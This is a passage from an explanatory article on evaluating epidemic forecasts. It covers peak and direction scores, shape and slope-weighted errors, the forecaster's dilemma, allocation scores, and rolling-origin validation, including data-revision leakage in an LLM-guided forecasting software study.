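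where the hats mark the forecast. The late forecast above has a timing error of one week and a size error of zero. The flat line has no peak, and its highest count is 500 too low. Steady growth has its highest count in the last week, which shows only that the forecaster expected no peak within the month.

Tabataba and colleagues list other features that forecasters can score in the same way. These include the take-off, which is the first week when the rise in cases passes a threshold, and the number of weeks that cases stay above a level that would strain hospitals. In their test on the 2013–14 influenza season, no method was best on every feature.

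These errors and RMSE can lead to different judgements of a model. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining neural networks with equations for the spread of disease. Several models with competitive RMSEs missed the timing and size of peaks. The measures can also agree, as Su and colleagues' own model had the lowest RMSE on all five datasets and the most accurate peaks.

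The timing and size of a peak can also become predictable at different times. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) combines an SIR model with data from past seasons to forecast peaks at hospitals in Santiago, Chile. The model gave useful peak dates at least two weeks ahead at every hospital, but its forecasts of peak size became reliable only once growth had begun to slow. Data from past seasons help greatly in predicting the date of a winter peak, but no such data exist for a new disease.

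Peak errors provide few tests of a model, because each wave has only one peak per place and neighbouring places often peak together. A year of weekly forecasts may contain only two or three independent tests. A small reporting delay can also change the date of a peak. In the invented ten-week outbreak used earlier, cases were 90 in week 5 and 80 in week 6. If a laboratory had reported 12 of the week 5 cases a week late, the counts would have been 78 and 92, and a perfect forecast would have had a timing error of one week.

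Forecasters can avoid some of this false precision by giving a probability for each possible peak week. An evaluator can then judge those probabilities with the log score.

### Probabilities for rising, stable and falling

Many users mainly want to know which way cases are going. A forecaster can answer with three probabilities, after agreeing what "stable" means, such as within 10% of the last count. Let $F_1$ be the probability of a fall and $F_2$ the probability that cases fall or stay stable. A proper score is

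$$(F_1 - o_1)^2 + (F_2 - o_2)^2,$$

where $o_1$ is 1 if cases fell and 0 otherwise, and $o_2$ is 1 if they fell or stayed stable. Each term is a Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened.

If a forecaster gives 60% to a rise, 30% to stability and 10% to a fall, then $F_1 = 0.1$ and $F_2 = 0.4$. The score is 0.17 if cases rise, 0.37 if they are stable and 1.17 if they fall. The penalty is larger for being wrong by two categories than by one.

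Lopez and colleagues used a simpler test based on the 50% interval. They classed a forecast as rising if the whole interval was above the last known count, which implies at least a 75% chance of an increase. They classed it as falling if the whole interval was below that count, and as stable or uncertain otherwise. Stable or uncertain was the most common category. Forecasts of a rise were more common for peak weeks than for weeks when cases were increasing, a pattern that WIS alone would not have revealed. Teams therefore tended to recognise growth late and then expect it to continue.

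Their test can't distinguish a forecaster who is sure that cases will stay flat from one who has no idea, because both forecasters' intervals contain the last count. Stating each forecast as three probabilities does show the difference.

A score for direction can also hide a missed turn. In the ten-week outbreak, cases rise four times in a row and then fall five times. Someone who always predicts the same direction as last week gets seven of eight forecasts right and misses only the turn. A fair test of direction should therefore include this rule as a baseline. Direction scores also ignore the size of a change and any rise and fall within the forecast period. The outbreak in the table above had 500 cases both before the forecast and in week 3, so a three-week forecast of "stable" would have been correct despite the peak in between.

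### Scoring the shape of the curve

Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022), in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, compare four weeks of forecasts with standard shapes. These include a surge (1, 2, 4, 8), a steady increase (1, 2, 3, 4), a steady decrease (4, 3, 2, 1), a curve near its peak, a curve past its peak and a flat line.

Each curve has a flatness $\phi$, which is 1 for a perfectly flat line and approaches 0 as the average weekly change grows. The curve's similarity to the flat shape is $2\phi - 1$. Its similarity to any other shape is $(1-\phi)$ times its correlation with that shape. The forecast and the actual counts are each converted into a list of six similarities. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for identical shapes and can fall as low as −1.

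If none of the changing curves in the earlier example counts as even partly flat, the late peak scores 0.39, the flat line −0.47 and steady growth −0.60. The late forecast now has clearly the highest score, but it is still well below 1. The score compares the curves week by week, so it reduces the penalty for a delay without removing it.

The score is designed not to depend on the size of the epidemic. A forecast of 8,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 cases would be ten times too high every week and still get a perfect 1, so the score is useful only alongside one that accounts for the number of cases. Srivastava and colleagues also applied it only to single curves and left forecasts with probabilities for later work.

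They tested it on forecasts from the US hub, comparing the hub's ensemble, which combines the models' numbers, with one that averages the models' shapes. They called a trend "changing" if the shape of the actual counts over the next four weeks had a negative score against the shape one week earlier.

| Forecasts of cases | All weeks | Continuing trend | Changing trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
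| Ensemble of shapes | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When the trend changed, the hub's ensemble gave almost no information about the new shape. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that some models did predict changes, but that the hub lost this information by taking the mean or median of their numbers. The comparison somewhat favours their ensemble, since they built it in the same space that the score measures. For deaths, which follow cases, the hub's ensemble scored much better in weeks when the trend changed, at 0.55.

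### Giving rising weeks more weight

Another approach is to calculate an ordinary error separately for each phase of the epidemic. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* does this for the mpox epidemic of 2022–23. Standard statistical models were most often best while cases were rising, but models that build an epidemic out of several overlapping waves did best the rest of the time. A single average would have favoured the overlapping-wave models, which may be the wrong choice for someone who has to act while cases are rising.

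Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions*, weight each week by how fast cases were rising. The slope-weighted RMSE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2\,\Delta_t}{\sum_t \Delta_t}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \max(\tilde y_t - \tilde y_{t-1},\, 0),$$

where $\tilde y_t$ is a smoothed count. Their reason is that vaccination and information campaigns are most urgent when cases are increasing.

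They forecast weekly cases two weeks ahead in eight US cities, counties and states during 2024. Their main model predicted each place's cases from up to 25 weeks of past counts in all eight, and another used only the place's own past counts. The baseline was a simple average of the last four weeks.

| Model | Slope-weighted RMSE | Slope-weighted bias |
|---|---|---|
| All eight places | 1.75 | −0.19 |
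| Own past only | 2.00 | −0.56 |
| Four-week average | 2.11 | −0.80 |

The main model had a lower slope-weighted RMSE than the own-past model in six of the eight places. The main model seems to reflect how the disease actually spreads. Its forecasts for San Diego relied most on cases in Illinois 23 to 24 weeks earlier, and an independent analysis of virus genomes traced San Diego's largest cluster in the study to Illinois about six months before. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Craddock and colleagues chose the smoothing window that gave the lowest errors on the same 42 weeks of forecasts.

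Slope weighting has a serious gap because it gives every week of decline a weight of zero. In the four-week example, using unsmoothed counts, the weights are 300, 200, 0 and 0. Steady growth gets the best slope-weighted RMSE, 88, although it predicts 2,531 cases in a week that has 250. The late peak gets 265 and the flat line 392, and the order of those two does seem like an improvement on RMSE. The score can show whether a forecaster saw the upswing, but not whether they saw the peak.

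### The forecaster's dilemma

The success of the growth forecast is an example of a general problem with scoring forecasts only on weeks chosen by their outcome. Suppose that in any week there is a 10% chance that growth will end the next week. One forecaster says 10% every week, which is correct, and another always says 100%. Over all weeks, their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.90, where lower is better. If someone scores only the weeks when growth did end, the first forecaster gets 0.81 and the second gets a perfect 0.

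Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, another knew only the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
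|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. On the highest 5%, it also had the best CRPS and log score, so even proper scores can rank a bad forecaster first if an evaluator chooses which outcomes to score after seeing them.

The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes too. But turns in an epidemic are hard to predict. A model can't predict a surge without an early signal in the data, and none of the models in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) predicted one.

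Weighting errors by the slope of the case curve can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Lerch and colleagues explain that if a proper score is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecast that scores best on average is proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ rather than equal to the true distribution $g(y)$. Suppose there were 100 cases last week, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of 200 next week and a 90% chance of 80. The best number to report is the mean, 92, under ordinary RMSE, but 200 under slope-weighted RMSE, because weeks when cases fall get no weight.

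There are ways to emphasise growth without this fault. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold $z$, so an evaluator can put the weight on the thresholds:

$$\int w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}(y \le z)\right)^2 dz.$$

If $w(z)$ is 1 above the last known count and 0 below it, the score measures only what the forecaster said about growth. It still includes every week, even those when cases fell, so a false alarm worsens the score. In the simulation, with a similar weight on high values, the extremist scored 0.575 and the perfect forecaster scored 0.018.

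For single numbers, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) solves the problem by splitting an ordinary error into parts for different ranges of values. Squared error can be written as

$$(x-y)^2 = 2\int_{\min(x,y)}^{\max(x,y)} |y-z|\,dz,$$

and the part above the last count uses only values of $z$ above it. In the example with 100 cases last week, reporting 92 now has an expected score of 1,000 and reporting 200 has one of 12,600. The honest forecast is no longer at a disadvantage.

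Such weights may not help identify the better model. The long-run average scored 0.019 in the weighted test, almost the same as the perfect forecaster, while the ordinary CRPS separated them clearly (0.57 against 0.46). In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted statistical tests generally had no advantage over unweighted ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weights help when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. An epidemic model that forecasts growth well and quiet periods badly could easily fit that description.

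### Are phase scores still worth reporting?

Scores split by phase carry the same risk, since nobody can be sure a week was a peak until cases decline in later weeks. The "changing trend" weeks in the shape study have this problem too. Even a perfect forecaster would tend to predict too few cases in weeks chosen because cases rose. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecasts average only 0.67 when the outcome is 2. Lopez and colleagues report that teams generally predicted too few cases in growth phases and too many in declines, and some of that error was therefore unavoidable.

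The very low coverage is harder to explain by selection. If 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes overall and growth weeks make up a fifth of the record, coverage in those weeks can't be below 75%, even if every miss happens there. It could fall to 50% only if growth weeks made up a tenth of the record or less. Most teams also had coverage well below 95% over all weeks together. Selection can't explain that, so the forecasts were overconfident, and splitting coverage by phase shows when.

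The best defence of phase scores is that they work as diagnostics rather than contest scores. Teams sent their forecasts to the hub before anyone had defined the phases, so they could not have exaggerated to improve a phase score. Reich and colleagues mention the forecaster's dilemma and answer that failures over many weeks and several waves point to a systematic fault.

The defence is weaker when researchers use such a score to choose a model. A model that always predicts high will do well in rising weeks by accident, so the wrong model can win without anyone cheating. Reich and colleagues describe one, Karlen-pypm, that predicted upswings of COVID-19 fairly accurately but often predicted far too many cases near the peak. Judged on upswings alone, it would look like an excellent choice. In the mpox study, all three models predicted too few cases in rising weeks, so the winner did not always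 predict high, but only its errors in the other weeks could show whether it raised more false alarms.

It is safer to split the record by what forecasters knew or said at the time. An evaluator can take every week in which a forecaster gave a turn at least a 50% chance and count how often a turn followed. False alarms then count against the forecaster, and Lerch and colleagues confirm that grouping by the forecast causes no dilemma.

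Agreement between models can serve the same purpose. In the shape study, the models' agreement on cases was above 0.25, on a scale with a maximum of 1, in about 60% of the weeks and states. In those weeks and states, the ensemble of shapes never scored below about 0.25, while the hub's ensemble still had scores near −1. A health official could use the models' agreement in real time, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the outcome.

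### Scoring the decision

A forecast matters to a planner through what it leads them to do, so one can also score the result of acting on it. Suppose a hospital prepares exactly as many beds as each forecast in the four-week example predicts. Preparing a bed for a week costs 1 unit, and each patient without a bed costs $L$ units. The total costs are:

| Cost of a missing bed, $L$ | Late peak | Flat line | Steady growth |
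|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,800 | 3,600 | 6,194 |
| 5 | 5,300 | 6,000 | 6,344 |
| 20 | 12,800 | 18,000 | 7,094 |

Each forecast scores best at one of these weights. If a shortage is twice as bad as an empty bed, the flat line scores best, as it did on RMSE. If a shortage is 20 times as bad, the forecast of steady growth scores best, even though it is absurd, because planning beds with it almost never leaves a patient without one.

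A forecaster who gives a whole distribution can serve all three hospitals. If supplies cost $C$ per unit and shortages cost $L$, the best amount to prepare is the quantile at probability $1 - C/L$, which is the median when $L = 2C$ and the 95% quantile when $L = 20C$. Averaging the losses over a suitable range of costs gives the CRPS, which WIS approximates. WIS can therefore be seen as a decision score for many planners at once, though Bracher and colleagues didn't choose its weights to match any real set of costs.

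In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues consider a different decision, in which an official has to divide $K$ units of a scarce supply among several places. The best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. If place $i$ receives $x_i$ units and turns out to need $y_i$, the *allocation score* is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i) - \max\Bigl(0,\, \sum_i y_i - K\Bigr).$$

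The first term is the unmet need. The second is the shortage that was unavoidable because supplies were too low. Suppose an official has 10 units and sends 2 to one place and 8 to another, but the first turns out to need 1 and the second 10. Two units of need go unmet, but one was unavoidable because the total need was 11, so the score is 1.

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of US hospital admissions made 14 days ahead during the first Omicron wave, with an imaginary supply of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, the model JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the truth in many states, but using them to divide the supply would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select predicted too few admissions but better identified which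 states would need the most, and it had the best allocation score.

Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed more closely, with the same four models at the top of both rankings. Only the hub's main ensemble did better than a rule that used no forecast and divided the supplies by population. The ensemble averaged 389 avoidable units of unmet need, against the rule's 464.

The allocation score can show whether a forecast caught one state peaking before another, which is useful when supplies can move between them, but not whether it caught a turn that happens everywhere at once. In an example from Gerding and colleagues, doubling the forecast for every place leaves the division of supplies, and therefore the score, unchanged. A model that predicted continued growth in all 50 states just before a national peak could still get a perfect allocation score.

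## How should models be tested on data they have not seen?

Modellers can test a model's forecasts on a past epidemic by stopping at one date after another and predicting the next few weeks from the earlier counts alone. Forecasters call this rolling-origin validation. The origin is the last week of data that the model may use.

### Twelve weeks, one origin at a time

Here is another invented outbreak, which peaks in week 6:

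| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 |

Suppose a modeller wants to compare the usual baseline, which repeats the last count, with a growth rule, which multiplies the last count by the latest weekly ratio for each week ahead. In week 5 that ratio is 140/80, or 1.75, so the growth rule predicts 245, 429 and 750 cases for the next three weeks. The test has four steps:

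1. Use weeks 1 to 4 to forecast weeks 5, 6 and 7.
2. Add week 5, fit everything again, and forecast weeks 6, 7 and 8.
3. Keep adding a week until the origin is week 9, the last one with three later weeks to forecast.
4. Average the errors separately for forecasts one, two and three weeks ahead.

These are the growth rule's forecasts:

| Weeks used | Weeks forecast | Forecasts | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
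| 1–4 | 5–7 | 160, 320, 640 | 140, 200, 180 |
| 1–5 | 6–8 | 245, 429, 750 | 200, 180, 120 |
| 1–6 | 7–9 | 286, 408, 583 | 180, 120, 60 |
| 1–7 | 8–10 | 162, 146, 131 | 120, 60, 30 |
| 1–8 | 9–11 | 80, 53, 36 | 60, 30, 15 |
| 1–9 | 10–12 | 30, 15, 7.5 | 30, 15, 8 |

And these are the average absolute errors of both methods:

| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule | 39 | 128 | 289 |
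| Baseline | 48 | 83 | 95 |

The growth rule is better one week ahead and three times worse at three weeks. A single average over all the forecasts would hide its advantage at the shortest horizon. (RMSE hides it too. Both methods have an RMSE of 51 one week ahead, because the growth rule's error of 106 just after the peak counts so heavily.)

Refitting a model for each test includes redoing any smoothing, using only the data available at the time of the forecast. If the modeller first replaces each weekly count with the average of that week and its two neighbours, the smoothed value for week 6 includes part of the count for week 7, so a forecast of week 7 made from it uses the data it is supposed to predict.

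### Why not hold out random weeks?

In many fields, researchers test a model by holding out randomly chosen observations and predicting them from the rest. With an epidemic, this lets the model use data from after the week it is predicting. Suppose the modeller leaves out one week at a time and predicts its count as the average of the counts for the weeks before and after. Over weeks 5 to 10, the average error is 14 cases, far lower than the errors of 39 and 48 above for the same weeks. But this method can't be used to forecast, because it needs next week's count to predict this week's.

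Holding out random data points also favours flexible curves, which are good at filling gaps. In the earlier example, leaving out week 4 and refitting the cubic, model B, gives a prediction of 753 cases for that week, when the true count is 800. Model A gives 720. The cubic is closer on this test, but its prediction for four weeks after the end of the data is still 59% too low.

### How much history should a model use?

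In the steps above, the record available to the model grows with each origin, which forecasters call an expanding window. A sliding window keeps a fixed length by dropping the oldest week whenever it adds a new one. The growth rule in effect uses a two-week sliding window.

The choice of fitting window matters most around the change from growth to decline. In week 7, an exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of all seven counts predicts 488 cases for week 8, because five of the six weekly changes were increases. The two-week window gives 162, much closer to the true 120. But short windows are sensitive to errors in single counts. If reporting delays reduce the week 7 count from 180 to 160, the two-week forecast for week 10 falls by 38%, while the forecast from the full record falls by only 9%.

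Researchers have tried to find a good window length from the data. *EpiFlow*, which forecasts hospital admissions in Virginia with the help of wastewater data, found that longer histories made the series less predictable, and settled on windows of 10 to 16 weeks. The evidence for changing the length as an epidemic develops is mixed. *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation* (2022) adjusted the window according to how well the model had fitted the previous two, which saved the modellers from having to pick a length but gave results much like those from fixed windows. In *Small Area Estimation of Case Growths for Timely COVID-19 Outbreak Detection* (2023), an algorithm that chose windows for individual counties beat every fixed length at predicting cases seven days ahead. It also beat windows chosen by validation over time, which suggests that the length that worked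 best in the recent past isn't always the best one now.

### Using the counts as they stood

A fair test must also use only the data that forecasters had on the forecast date. Lauer and colleagues list late and revised reports among the basic difficulties of forecasting infectious diseases. Suppose a region had 90 hospital admissions last week and 100 this week, but only 80 of this week's had reached the health authority by the forecast date. A forecaster working at the time would see a fall of 11%, while someone repeating the forecast a year later with the final record would see a rise of 11% and would probably make a better forecast without a better model.

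A prominent result in 2026 depended largely on this difference. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to write and improve forecasting programs. The programs were tested on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. The average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the CDC hub ensemble's 29.1. But the new programs used the record as it stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's teams had worked from each week's provisional counts.

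Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means that the new programs did better than the ensemble:

| Later change in the last count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
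| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The programs and the ensemble were equally good where revisions hardly changed the counts, but the programs appeared to be 31% better where revisions changed the last count by more than a quarter. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference.

Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain virtually the entire gain. That seems slightly too strong given the middle rows of the table, where the programs were still 5% to 10% better, but even small revisions reveal some information. When Bracher and Funk sorted state-weeks by the number of admissions added or removed instead of the percentage, the programs were only 2% better across the three fifths with changes of ten or fewer. Matching the ensemble is still a good result for software that writes its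 own models, though it falls short of an 11% improvement.

The remedy is to save a dated copy of the data every time the authorities publish it. Such archives exist for some diseases, but Bracher and Funk find that many retrospective studies don't use them, or mention the problem only as a limitation.

### A test without a turn

Suppose the modeller with the 12-week outbreak runs the rolling test in week 5, with only five counts. One week ahead, the growth rule has an average error of 7 cases, compared with 40 for the baseline. The growth rule also has a smaller error two and three weeks ahead. It then predicts 750 cases for week 8, when the actual count is 120. The modeller correctly tested the rule on counts not used to make the forecasts, but cases rose in every week of the test.

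Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, ran into the same limit when they tried to teach ordinary statistical models about peaks. They multiplied a model's forecast $\hat y$ by a factor that shrinks as the predicted cases add up, imitating the loss of susceptible people:

$$\tilde y = \hat y\, e^{-\theta \sum \hat y}.$$

If $\theta$ is zero, the forecast is the same as the original model's. Larger values bend it down sooner. Rolling validation sets $\theta$ to the value that would have given the smallest squared errors across all the earlier forecast dates. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the best value stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, because rolling validation could measure the effect of a turn only after one had started. The value had reached 1.01 by day 140, and the adjusted model then followed the second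 wave better than the original did.

On real COVID-19 admissions, the adjustment cut the average error of three simple models by about 10% overall and by about 21% during the first Omicron wave. The overall figure is better evidence because the adjustment can only lower a forecast, which helps in a period chosen for its peak. This selection problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. The adjustment also reduced the error of the US hub's ensemble by about 5%.

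Can a modeller make up for a missing turn by adding more places? Usually not by much, because neighbouring regions tend to rise and fall together. If the errors in every pair of $n$ regions have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is only eight or nine. Fifty states in one wave can show whether a model copes with different population sizes and reporting systems, but they are much closer to one test of a turn than to fifty.

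### Can a penalty replace the test?

Holding back data is expensive when there are only a few weeks of it. Information criteria offer an alternative, since they use all the data for fitting and then charge each model for its parameters. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters and $\hat L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower AIC is better. A parameter that describes nothing real still raises $\ln \hat L$ by about half a unit on average, because it lets the model fit noise, and it lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about the same amount. AIC corrects for both effects with a penalty of one unit of $\ln \hat L$ per parameter, which is 2 on the AIC scale.

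The penalty is too small when there are few observations, so statisticians add a correction:

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. The cubic model B has four coefficients, plus the size of the errors, which makes $k = 5$. With six counts, $n-k-1$ is zero and the correction is infinite, so AICc rejects the cubic however low its RMSE. Plain AIC would not have helped much, since it prefers the even more flexible quartic.

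If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with constant spread, AIC depends on the data only through RMSE:

$$\text{AIC} = 2n\ln(\text{RMSE}) + 2k + \text{constant}.$$

An extra parameter is then worthwhile only if it multiplies RMSE by $e^{-1/n}$ or less, a reduction of at least about 3% with 30 counts and 7% with 13.

AIC assumes that errors are independent, which is false for cumulative counts. For the 21 totals from the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, the Gompertz curve's AIC is 21 points better than the logistic curve's, a lead that looks decisive. If the 21 totals contained only as much information as five independent counts, the lead would be about 5 points. AIC also can't compare a model of new cases with a model of totals, because the two likelihoods describe different data. Its penalty corrects for noise in past data but doesn't account for future changes, such as a school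 closure next week.

*EpiFlow* uses AIC only to decide how many past weeks its baseline models should include, then tests the forecasts on later data.

### Adding up one-step errors

*Accumulated prediction error*, a criterion due to Rissanen, is closer to rolling-origin validation. The modeller predicts each count from all the earlier ones, and adds up the errors:

$$\text{APE} = \sum_{t=m}^{n-1} \left(y_{t+1} - \hat y_{t+1\mid t}\right)^2,$$

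where $\hat y_{t+1\mid t}$ is the forecast of week $t+1$ from weeks 1 to $t$, and $m$ is the first origin. Forecasters who give probabilities can add up log scores instead. There is no need to count parameters, because a model with too many of them makes poor forecasts while the data are few, and those errors stay in the sum.

For the 12-week outbreak, starting from week 2, the total is about 15,800 for the growth rule and 18,000 for the baseline. The growth rule therefore scores better on this criterion, even though its forecasts three weeks ahead are much worse than the baseline's. A modeller who needs longer forecasts has to add up the errors at that horizon. A single forecast, made at the peak, accounts for 71% of the growth rule's total.

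Choosing a model by its past predictions doesn't guarantee good future ones either. Much of the early theory concerned whether this method would eventually pick the right model. *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (2007) observes that it was still unclear how well the chosen model would predict future values, and analyses this for models that predict each value from earlier ones.

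### Thirty-seven outbreaks and four curves

Bürger, Chowell and Lara-Diaz (2019), in *Comparative analysis of phenomenological growth models applied to epidemic outbreaks*, set out to find the most suitable curve for each of 37 outbreaks, 25 of them of Ebola. They compared the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve and a generalised version of each. The generalised logistic is

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC^p\left(1-\frac{C}{K}\right),$$

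where the extra parameter $p$ can slow early growth, as in the generalised-growth model. They fitted each curve to new cases by least squares, and ranked the four by their RMSE on those same counts. The generalised logistic had the lowest RMSE, or shared it, in 30 of the 37 outbreaks.

The generalised logistic could not have fitted worse than the plain logistic, which is the same curve with $p = 1$. Its better fits than the generalised Gompertz curve are more informative, since both have three parameters. Bürger and colleagues did not penalise extra parameters, but their published errors allow a rough check with the formula above. The plain logistic would score better than the generalised logistic in five outbreaks under AIC and in six under AICc. The sixth is smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972, with only 13 weekly counts. The extra parameter lowers RMSE there from 31.1 to 28.5, which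 is just enough to justify including it under AIC but not under AICc.

So the extra parameter usually improved the description of the outbreak enough to justify including it. This doesn't show whether it would have improved a forecast, because Bürger and colleagues fitted the curves to each whole outbreak, including the decline. Someone forecasting during the growth phase has to estimate $K$ and $p$ without data from the decline. Bürger and colleagues leave prediction to future research.

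### Did the best fit give the best forecast?

*Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* compares ways of fitting the same model to the same data. The frequentist method was least squares. The two Bayesian methods began with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each parameter value before the data arrive, and then used the data to update it. One used uniform priors, under which all values within a range are equally plausible, and the other used mostly bell-shaped priors.

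All three methods fitted data from simulated epidemics well, so the quality of the fit could hardly show which would forecast best. Their forecasts sometimes differed widely. With 70 days of data from an epidemic just past its peak, the RMSE over the next ten days was 9.6 and 8.5 cases for the two Bayesian methods and 198 for least squares. Least squares had estimated the transmission rate at 16.2 per day, when the true value was 0.5.

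That gap is a little suspicious. The mean absolute error for least squares was 197, almost the same as the RMSE, so the forecast must have been wrong by nearly the same amount on all ten days, including the first. A smooth curve that fitted day 70 well would not be so far off on day 71. Either the fit was already poor by the end, or the forecast and the data were misaligned in time.

The 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco gives a more convincing example. Daily cases peaked at 2,319 on day 32. These are the RMSEs of forecasts for the next 30 days:

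| Days of data | Bayesian, uniform priors | Bayesian, bell-shaped priors | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,473 | 6,263 | 12,505 |
| 25 | 9,902 | 943 | 954 |
| 30 | 682 | 681 | 8,613 |

On day 25, least squares was about ten times as accurate as the Bayesian method with uniform priors. Five days later, it was about 13 times less accurate. The estimated share of infections that doctors reported explains most of this change. On day 25, the method with uniform priors estimated that share at 74%, which implies that most of the city was still susceptible and cases could keep rising. Least squares and the other Bayesian method estimated 1%, which implies so many unreported infections that the epidemic had to peak soon. On day 30, both Bayesian methods estimated 3%, and least squares estimated 100%. The forecast depended on this share, but case counts from the growth phase weren't enough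 to determine it.

A researcher who had tested the methods on only one of these dates might have drawn the wrong conclusion. The study found that no method was best overall across its six datasets. The Bayesian methods tended to do better before a peak, and in real outbreaks least squares tended to do better afterwards. The study's finer comparisons need some caution, since its tables of 10-day and 30-day forecasts for Cumberland, Maryland, are identical in every entry, which can't be right.

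### The luck of the winner

A modeller who tries many models on the same held-out weeks will probably overstate how good the winner is. Suppose that many models are all exactly as good as the baseline, so that each has a true relative score of 1. On a limited set of test weeks, chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the models' luck is independent, the best score will typically be:

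| Models tried | Best score, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |

With 1,000 models, the winner seems to be 16% better than the baseline, but on new data its average score would return to 1, equal to the baseline's. This apparent advantage is smaller when the models resemble one another, as real models often do, and larger when the test period is short. Every variation counts as another model, including a different window length, smoothing method or start date.

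Modellers usually divide the later data in two. They choose a model using the *validation* weeks, then report its score on *test* weeks that were not used in the choice. In an epidemic, the test weeks should come last.

This precaution is essential for software that searches for models automatically. In the system built by Aygün and colleagues, a language model rewrites a forecasting program, the computer scores the new version, and a search algorithm decides which version to develop next. Scores typically levelled off after 300 to 1,000 versions, and choosing the best of so many was bound to produce a validation score that overstated the program's accuracy on new data. To keep this from distorting the main comparison, they ran a new search for each forecasting period. Each search could use only the preceding six weeks for validation, and the chosen program then forecast the weeks that followed.

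This was a sound way to avoid choosing a model that had scored well by luck, but it did not address revised data. The validation weeks and the later forecasts both used the corrected record, so a model could still benefit from corrections that would not have been available at the time of the forecast.

A second result from the same work is weaker. Aygün and colleagues report 14 strategies that beat the hub's ensemble, some of which combined the ideas of two existing models. They picked these out of more than 30 candidates by their scores in the evaluation period itself. Each strategy made 624 forecasts in that period, across 52 places and four horizons, but on only three dates. Several strategies could easily have beaten the ensemble at once by chance on those dates, especially since many of them were built from the same models.

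### Forecasting before anyone knows the outcome

The safest test is to submit forecasts publicly before the outcome occurs. Then nobody can tune a model to the answer, use corrected counts by accident, or drop the forecasts that went badly. Gibson and colleagues call real-time forecasting in the hubs the gold standard, and Bracher and Funk recommend it for anyone who wants to compare a new method with the hubs' models.

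The automatic search has since passed this test. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, entered a revised version in the US hubs during the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first for all three diseases it forecast: influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. They see no conflict with their criticism of the earlier result, because the new version combined several programs instead of selecting one, and because the relative performance of models changes a lot over time. The real-time result shows that the approach can work, but it doesn't support the 11% claimed for the previous season.

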